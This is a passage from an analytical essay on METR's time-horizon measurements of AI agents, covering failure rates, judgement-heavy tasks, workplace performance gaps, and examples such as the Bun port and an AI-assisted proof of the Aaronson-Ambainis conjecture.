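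METR staff accept that agents fail more often on longer tasks partly because they have more chances to fail, but they dispute that the failure rate is constant. In their data, it falls as a task goes on. They also warn against equating human minutes with agent steps, since an agent may write in one go what a person builds up through many small edits. A single constant rate per minute also can't explain why the same model has very different horizons in different fields.

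The failure rate across many runs can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. About 26% of runs fail in the first hour. After three hours, most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, so only about 7% of the remaining runs fail in the next hour, even though the hourly chance of failure on each task hasn't changed.

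There is good evidence that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83% of cases, repeated attempts by one model at one task all ended the same way, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%.

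A 50% horizon therefore mostly describes which tasks an agent can do, and only partly how often it fails at those tasks. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and successes could be recognised perfectly, five attempts would finish 97% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, no number of attempts would finish more than about two thirds. Voting had the same problem with the hard positions in Checkers Jumping.

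### Work that no program can score

METR's original tasks are unusually tidy, since each has clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For the November 2026 update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers considered useful.

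In news accounts of the second result, both Newsroom America and Faisal quote METR as rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Yet the summary at the top of Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The quoted rating contradicts that summary, but it is compatible with METR not wanting to use any of the designs, since a proposal can be about good enough to take seriously and still not be worth the time to build.

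Judgement of this kind is hard to train because no program can check a choice of research direction, and it may take a year to see whether the choice was good. The same delay makes premise 4 doubtful for plans lasting years. The new results are consistent with that explanation, but they include only a few judgement tasks, which also differ from coding in ways other than the speed of feedback. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

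Reports from workplaces suggest a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

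Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to Faisal's summary. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Naam's longer time horizons are converted from scores on Epoch's index rather than measured by METR. The human times also aren't equivalent, because METR times people who are new to the problem, while an employee who knows the code may do the same job in a fraction of the time. And some requests at work are impossible as stated, as Naam acknowledges. If a quarter of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success on tasks of any length. Even so, these effects would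 have to be very large to explain a factor of more than 30, and Hong's results don't depend on any conversion. Agents are clearly less dependable on ordinary office work than one would expect from METR's chart.

### The Bun port and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof

Some completed projects go far beyond the measured horizons. Sumner supervised the port of Bun for 11 days and guesses that it would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours of work. Cotra mentions several other software projects from early 2026, including a C compiler and a port of a large game, that would have taken people weeks or months. She thinks agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks when METR measured about 12 hours.

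METR would probably not count the port as a single 6,000-hour task, because it requires a task to be one coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. Under this rule, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Sumner's estimate averages about four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 files. The port's success is good evidence for premise 2 for work that divides as well as this did.

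The agents also had little need to judge what the program should do, because the old version already did it. They could find where the new version fell short by running the compiler and the test suite, usually within minutes. Where the instructions were poor, Sumner noticed and changed them. An agent asked to design a better competitor to Bun would have had no such reference, and it might take a year of use to find out whether the design was right.

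The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a better test of depth. The conjecture, long open in quantum computing theory, implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through it and understood it.

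The parts of a proof depend on one another, unlike those of the port. A lemma is worth proving only if it fits into an argument that doesn't exist yet, so the system had to judge early steps by where they might lead. But we can't tell from a finished proof how far ahead the system looked before starting. It can try many routes and keep the one that works, because a failed route uses only computing time. This kind of search isn't possible in construction, where a builder might discover in the third year that the foundations are wrong.

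A proof checker helps with this kind of search because it rejects invalid steps, however convincing the accompanying text is. But it doesn't measure whether a valid step brings the proof closer to the goal, so the system still needed a way to estimate which routes were promising. People had also supplied the goal, an exact statement that experts already considered important. Choosing such a statement is closer to the judgement that METR found lacking.

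Neither project provides a success rate. One completed port and one proof show that agents can complete such tasks, but to compare them with a 50% or 80% horizon we would need to know how many similar attempts failed, and failures are rarely reported.

### Working hours, planning depth and time span

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so it can't assign a length to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which nobody had ever completed. For tasks that people have completed, the time includes reading, typing, looking things up and correcting mistakes, as well as working out dependent steps. Kasparov saw his winning line against Topalov in about fifteen minutes, but most people could spend the same time copying addresses into a spreadsheet without planning anything.

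Human time also depends on what people are good at. A person needs days to check ten thousand entries by hand, but a three-line program does it immediately. If METR's longer tasks also tend to be deeper, rising horizons are some evidence of deeper planning. Nobody has published a measurement of depth for these tasks, so it isn't clear how strong that evidence is.

Cotra suspects that the link gets weaker as tasks get longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, because each action depends on everything before it. A month's work divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller jobs. If divisibility were all that mattered, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts, which is premise 2 applied to a team.

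She doubts that it will fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that the written tasks leave out. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months, so the planner would need a horizon of more than 300 hours before workers with 80-hour horizons could start. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested rating tasks by how long a large team would need, which would exclude the hours added only by doing separable jobs one after another.

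Time span is even further from what METR measures. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. At four times the speed, an agent finishes a task that takes a person a working week in ten hours, and learns within that time whether its early decisions caused trouble. Setting up a pension takes a person an evening, and choosing trees to plant for timber may take a few days. Both tasks would fall within the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, but decades would pass before anyone could score the result.
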